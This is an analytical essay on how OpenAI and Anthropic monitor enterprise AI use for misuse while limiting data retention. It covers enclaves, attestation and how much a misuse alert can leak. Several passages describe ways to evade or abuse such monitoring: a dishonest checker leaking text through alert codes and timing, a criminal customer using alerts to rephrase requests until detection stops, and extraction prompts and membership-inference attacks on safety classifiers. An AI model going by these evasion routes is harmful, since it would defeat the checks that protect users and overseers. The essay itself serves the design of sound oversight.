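EFS entered public beta in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Customers can use it through Anthropic's platform, including the version sold on Amazon's cloud, and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft's platform is due to follow.

Until EFS is ready for everyone, Anthropic is letting eligible organisations use its Fable models under ordinary ZDR. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this to the organisations' internal business applications, although some companies that build products on Claude may extend the arrangement to eligible business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Anthropic's classifiers still check each request as it arrives.

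For eligible Amazon Bedrock customers, this transitional period ends on 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. They will have ZDR until then, after which Amazon will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, without sharing it with the model's developer. AWS describes customer-managed keys and customer-owned storage as planned additions to the programme, but Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the platforms where the beta is available. A firm that buys Claude through Amazon should check before January 2027 which features it can turn on.

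The June rule still applies to everyone else. Anthropic's list of Covered Models grew to six with the addition of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and 30-day retention remains the default for all of them. Anthropic has given some customers a temporary exemption and is building a system that moves the stored data elsewhere. CX Today overstated this change in a September headline announcing that Anthropic had dropped the requirement.

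OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers in August, and planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a white paper in September. By late November, its documentation described the system as available for approved customers to configure, and referred to the white paper and the setup guide. The documentation doesn't specify how many customers use the system or which models require it. OpenAI still offers plain ZDR, so it has not made the new monitoring a general condition of using its models, whereas Anthropic made retention a general condition in June.

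### What these protections leave out

Ordinary users are the largest group outside these systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, and that ZDR never applied to them. EFS is also for organisations. If the lawyer uses a personal subscription at home, or Kellner asks about lithium on her phone, the provider stores the conversation under its consumer terms and its staff may review it.

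When OpenAI's scan flags a business customer's image as possible child sexual abuse material, a person checks it, under both Private Retention and ZDR. American law requires OpenAI to report apparent abuse material, and the human check should stop some innocent images from reaching the authorities. But if the scan wrongly flags a photograph from a doctor's records or a family law case, a stranger will see it.

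Some features store data because they can't work otherwise. Under its ordinary ZDR agreements, Anthropic still keeps files uploaded through its file service until the customer deletes them, and it stores some data for up to 24 hours when a customer asks for answers in a fixed format. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results on its graphics chips for up to 24 hours so that the model doesn't have to process the same long document twice. These exceptions are minor compared with keeping full conversations for 30 days, but a lawyer who promised a client that no copy of a contract would exist for even an hour could break that promise by uploading it as a file.

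Legal demands are harder to assess. If the conversations are stored in the law firm's own cloud account instead of on the provider's servers, an opponent would normally have to request them from the firm, which could then argue that they are privileged. This is an improvement on the New York Times case, where the people who wrote the chats had no part in the dispute over them.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* also raises the possibility, which neither company has addressed, that someone suing the provider might try to reach logs on its customers' servers. American courts can require a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". A provider could argue that it has none of these, because the customer owns the storage and can revoke the keys. The other side could reply that the provider's software reads the logs every day.

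Plain ZDR largely avoids that argument, because the provider has nothing to produce after it discards the text. A firm that moves from ZDR to either of the new systems gets better warning of a stolen key or a misbehaving agent, but it also creates a searchable archive of its lawyers' questions. An opponent could demand that archive from the firm, and a thief who got into the firm's cloud account might be able to copy it.

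## What would a misuse check have to prove to satisfy both sides?

OpenAI and Anthropic say their staff can't read the conversations that their new monitoring systems search, but the software still has to read them. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* came out, neither company had published its exact criteria for misuse or an independent audit of its system's design. A lawyer who relies on the companies' promise is trusting that the software searches only for what the company describes and reports nothing else.

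Running the software in an enclave could reduce the need for trust. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal explains in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) that the service processes prompts on isolated hardware that customers can verify through attestation. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), Private Safety Processing is the other half of the product. It is unclear whether customers can verify the misuse check as well as the model. If they can't, the lawyer's computer might confirm that the right model is answering while an unverified program reads the same text.

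### What each side needs to know

Suppose the law firm's computer could attest the checker too. The firm would need it to meet five requirements:

- **Fixed rules that outsiders can inspect.** The attested fingerprint has to cover the classifier's weights, instructions, categories and thresholds. A change to any of them could turn a search for malware into a search for trade secrets.
- **A bounded output.** The checker may send only a code from a short list, because a free-text report could contain the termination clause itself.
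- **No covert copy.** Sanchit Vir Gogia, the analyst quoted by CBINEWS, observes that a system can't detect behaviour over time without remembering something. The checker therefore has to save data outside the enclave. It should encrypt the data with a key that only the approved checker can get, and destroy the key on a schedule. Any copy the host has secretly made then becomes unreadable.
- **A route of appeal.** Each alert needs a signed receipt that links it to the text and the version of the rules that produced it.
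- **Safe updates.** A new version should appear in a public log before it can read anything, and it shouldn't apply new rules to old conversations.

People worried about misuse would want proof that the checker reads every request. A customer that stores its own records could delete the incriminating ones before the checker reads them. The enclave could guard against this by keeping a fingerprint of each conversation as it happens, so that a missing record would raise an alert. Attestation would also show a regulator that the provider hasn't weakened the check to save money or please a large customer.

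Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, made a broader version of this case in a talk at USENIX Security 2026. Tetali argued that encryption, enclaves and attestation can improve both safety and privacy, because they give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a policy alone and don't make human access to user data routine. Many people assume instead that safety requires broad access to that data and that privacy means giving up useful safeguards.

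The argument is convincing for a bank that would otherwise insist on plain zero data retention, because under that arrangement the provider can't search across the bank's requests at all. It is weaker for ordinary ChatGPT users, because OpenAI's reviewers can already open their flagged chats, and sealing those chats would take that evidence away. Tetali also named incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems, and both are harder to handle when engineers can't see what went wrong.

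### How much can one alert reveal?

OpenAI has said it will receive only an alert's category and severity. Its August announcement didn't say how many categories there are, so suppose there are 16, with four levels of severity. That makes 64 possible alerts, so each alert carries at most 6 *bits* (2⁶ = 64), where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A termination clause of 600 characters takes up 4,800 bits in a plain text file, so a single alert can't contain it.

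A dishonest checker could leak private information through many alerts, for example by assigning a character to each of the 64 codes and spelling out a client's name in a dozen alerts. The enclave therefore has to limit how many alerts it sends. If it sent exactly one report a day, with a 65th code for "nothing to report", each report would carry about 6.02 bits, and a year of reports would carry about 2,200 bits, less than half of the clause.

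The provider also learns when an alert arrives and whose account it concerns:

| What the provider learns | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Category and severity | 64 | 6 bits |
| Time of the alert within a day, to the second | 86,400 | 16.4 bits |
| Which of a million accounts it concerns | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |

A dishonest checker could leak far more information through when it sends an alert than through the alert itself. Sending every report at a fixed time prevents this. The provider still needs to know which account triggered the alert, or it can't act on it.

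Capping the number of bits a misuse check can send out limits how much text can leak, but a short message can still do a lot of harm. If Ruth Kellner's account produces the code for "self-harm, high", those six bits reveal something she may not have told anyone.

A daily report would also arrive too late to stop an attack that takes a few hours. The checker could block a dangerous request immediately, inside the enclave, and report it later. But a refusal is usually shorter than a full answer, so the host might notice the block from the traffic.

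### Testing a sealed model

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built and tested several of the parts such a check would need. Their system answers questions about private data and doesn't look for misuse, so it shows what is technically possible but not how well a sealed check would catch criminals.

In one test, a person puts a confidential document into an enclave and other people ask a language model about it. The model should answer without revealing details the owner has marked as sensitive. The enclave signs a fingerprint that ties together the model, document, question and answer, so that someone can later prove which model produced which answer from which text. The model also generates the same number of tokens every time, padding where necessary, so the host can't estimate an answer's length from how long it takes.

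The signatures add little time. Hardware attestation added about 0.1% to the running time, plus roughly a minute at startup to fingerprint the weights, so a provider could attach a receipt to every alert.

Keeping sensitive details out of the answers was harder. Duddu and He wrote questions designed to extract them, and models with no protection except the enclave repeated them in 57% to 100% of cases. They then trained the models to resist such questions, and had another model read each answer and rewrite any that leaked. Leaks fell to 5% or less across the three kinds of task they tested.

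Even 5% would be far too much for a provider that handles millions of conversations. The researchers had also told the system in advance which details were sensitive. The extra reading took 8.6 seconds, while the answers took only two or three seconds to write. A checker that can send only one of 64 codes avoids most of these problems, because no prompt can make it send more than that.

Duddu and He also studied a problem with any search through stored conversations. If a checker opens only the suspicious ones, whoever runs the storage can see which ones they are without decrypting anything. An observer watching a standard search could pick out a relevant record 63% of the time, but only 5% of the time when the system read every record in a fixed order. The enclave could also sign a statement that it had read every record, which is the proof that people worried about misuse would want.

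The time needed to read every record grows in proportion to the number of records, and the researchers consider it prohibitive above 100,000. A two-person law firm's conversations over a month would probably stay below that limit, but a large bank's would exceed it.

### Can outsiders inspect a secret classifier?

An auditor would want a copy of the classifier to find out what it looks for, but an attacker with a copy could test thousands of wordings on their own computer until one passed.

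Apple's experience shows how quickly this can happen. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with fingerprints of known child abuse images. Within two weeks, a programmer had extracted the fingerprinting software from the iPhone's operating system, and others had made a meaningless image with the same fingerprint as a photo of a dog. Apple replied that this wasn't the final version and that a second, secret check on its servers would catch such tricks.

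A published classifier might also expose the people whose chats trained it. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) considers an attacker who poses as an ordinary user, sends prompts and watches which ones the classifier flags. The attacker then tries to work out from these decisions whether a particular conversation was in the training data. Someone with their own copy of the classifier could presumably run many more tests unnoticed. The danger is greatest for classifiers that recognise people in crisis, since their training examples probably include real people's disclosures.

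A provider can solve part of the problem with a *cryptographic commitment*, publishing a fingerprint of the classifier while keeping the classifier itself secret, as Meta does with WhatsApp's models. Customers can then confirm that the classifier in use is the one an auditor examined. But the fingerprint doesn't show what the classifier flags, so one that secretly flagged journalists would also have a valid fingerprint.

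Someone outside the company has to test the misuse check. In November 2026 OpenAI started a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Auditors with similar access could test a secret classifier and sign its fingerprint, and customers' computers could reject any version the auditors had not signed. The four organisations specialise in AI safety and in how models work, so privacy advocates would reasonably want an auditor of their own to sign as well.

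Auditors can try thousands of sample conversations and still miss a hidden trigger that responds to one unusual phrase. Publishing the written rules and the number of alerts in each category would help. If fraud alerts doubled after an update, outsiders would know to ask why. With these additions, auditors and commitments should catch most careless or overbroad rules, but they offer less protection against a provider that deliberately hides a narrow one.

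### When the alert goes to the attacker

Anthropic sends flags directly to the customer. This works when someone has stolen an API key or when one employee of a large bank is misusing the bank's account.

But suppose a gang has set up a law firm to buy access to a frontier model. The provider's alerts would help the gang learn to avoid detection. After each alert, the gang could try to find the conversations that triggered it and rephrase its requests, repeating this until the alerts stopped.

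A rogue employee and a criminal owner may send exactly the same requests, so the checker can't withhold alerts only from guilty customers. It could decide who receives an alert by the type of misuse suspected. Signs of a stolen key would go to the customer at once, while signs of weapons development would go to the provider first and to the customer after a delay. The delay would need a fixed limit, since nobody can appeal against an alert they don't know about. A thief who has taken over the customer's administrator account would still receive the customer's alerts, so the customer should also name a contact outside that account.

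A gang could also split the work between two front companies. OpenAI wants to catch people who coordinate across accounts, but in a system where each customer holds its own keys, each company's records might look harmless on their own. An enclave could compare the two sets only if both companies' keys gave it access. Honest customers would then have to accept software comparing their records with strangers' records.

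Duddu and He tested a similar system, in which several parties put private lists into an enclave and learn only which categories the lists share. In one of their examples, two parties compare the illicit patterns in their lists of flagged bank accounts. In a test that used Wikipedia summaries instead of bank records, the protected models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 out of 1 for naming the shared categories. That might be good enough to suggest where to look, but not to justify closing someone's account.

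### Telling a false alarm from an attack

OpenAI can't tell from a code alone whether a law firm is attacking a company or defending an accused hacker. Suspending every flagged account would mostly punish innocent customers, since nearly all alerts about rare crimes will be false, but sending alerts would serve little purpose if OpenAI ignored them.

Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags still adds value "by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". In its new system, the reviewer works for the customer, so if the customer is a gang, the reviewer will always report a false alarm.

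A provider could respond in stages. After one severe alert, it might stop helping the account with hacking but let the lawyer keep working on contracts. After several, it might ask the firm for an explanation, and suspend the account only if the firm gave none or the alerts continued. Mistakes would then do less harm, though a patient attacker could do some damage before the provider suspended the account.

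The explanation is difficult because the provider can't check it. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says the company may tell users why it acted against them and may reassess the decision if they appeal. In a sealed system, a user who appealed would have to supply the conversation as well as the argument. A signed receipt would let OpenAI confirm that the text is what the checker read. The receipt should cover every conversation behind the alert, or the gang could hand over only the harmless ones.

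The lawyer might be willing to show privileged files to an independent arbitrator but not to OpenAI. The appeal could also take place inside the enclave. The firm would add a document, such as the court record showing that it represents the accused hacker, and a stronger model would reconsider the case and send OpenAI a new code. No person would read the files, but the gang could forge a court record. In a serious case, someone would probably still have to read the text before making a final decision.

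Large banks raised this issue while Anthropic was designing its system. Help Net Security reports that Scott DePasquale, who heads the banking security group that took part, said its members helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Other customers need to know those conditions too, and a verifiable check could enforce them by refusing to release a conversation in any other case.

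### Could the provider widen the rules later?

Apple's photo-scanning plan had several features that a sealed misuse check would need. The phone would search only for images on a fixed list. Apple would learn nothing about an account's matches until there were about 30, and an employee would then review them before any report. To keep governments from adding other material, Apple would accept only images that child protection organisations in at least two countries had listed. It also promised to publish a fingerprint of the list, so users could confirm that everyone had the same one.

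These safeguards did not satisfy the critics. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and other prominent security researchers argued that scanning on people's own devices creates a tool for mass surveillance, whatever its original purpose. Once phones can search private files, they warned, extending the search takes only a policy change, and governments would press for one. They also doubted that scanning would work, since criminals could learn to evade it.

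Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later told a campaign group that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

Apple would have added a search to a private device, whereas OpenAI's misuse classifiers already read prompts on its servers. Sealing those classifiers would reduce what the company can see. But someone who now uses a local model would have to accept a new search if they moved to a sealed service.

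A language model classifier's rules are also easier to expand. Apple would have needed examples for its list to search for a new kind of image, while a classifier that understands text might need only another sentence in its instructions, such as one telling it to flag plans for an illegal protest.

A waiting period would make this harder. The provider would have to log any new category or new recipient of alerts some weeks before the change took effect, so customers could leave in the meantime. But the provider has to respond much faster to a new jailbreak, so it could be allowed to improve how the classifier recognises existing categories without waiting, as long as the auditors signed the update. The line between improving a category and adding a new one isn't always clear, because new training examples can greatly broaden a category such as "extremism" without changing its name.

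No technical rule can stop a parliament from openly requiring the check to search for a new category of content. A public log would at least warn people before the search began. Such a warning mattered when Apple announced its scanning plan before switching it on, then paused it after a month of protest.

### Could individual users have this too?

OpenAI apparently wants to offer sealed services to consumers as well as businesses. Faisal reports that the employee leading Private Inference called the test a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone". OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes work on private inference and storage for ChatGPT and future consumer devices, including connections to the company's safety systems. OpenAI is still adding the necessary hardware and has given no date for general availability.

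It would also have to give up training on those users' chats, because it couldn't use conversations that stay sealed.

The alerts are a bigger difficulty. A bank has a security team to receive them, but Kellner would receive her own. If someone had stolen her account, a message to her phone would be as useful as a fraud warning from her bank. If the alert concerned her own behaviour, it would either puzzle her or let her know she had been detected. The provider's copy would therefore matter more than it does for a business. It would also reveal more, because it would point to one person rather than to any of a bank's thousands of employees.

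An appeal would also be harder for the vet. To explain a flagged question about lethal doses, she might have to show a stranger her chats about her pregnancy and her lithium. An appeal inside the enclave would be better for her, because she could add proof that she is a vet without anyone reading her other chats. She would also need to keep her encryption keys safe, because if she lost them with her phone, she would lose the evidence for her appeal.

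WhatsApp's sealed features for summarising and drafting messages give an attacker little help, so Meta has less need to search for misuse across sessions. A sealed consumer version of GPT-6.2 Astra would be a much greater risk without such a search.

Threats of violence would be the hardest case for a consumer system. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, the checker could report a severe threat and name the account, but the police would have little to act on without the messages. The service would need a way to open a conversation in an emergency, perhaps by requiring both the provider and a judge to release a key. A corrupt employee or a government could try to misuse that procedure to read the lawyer's files.
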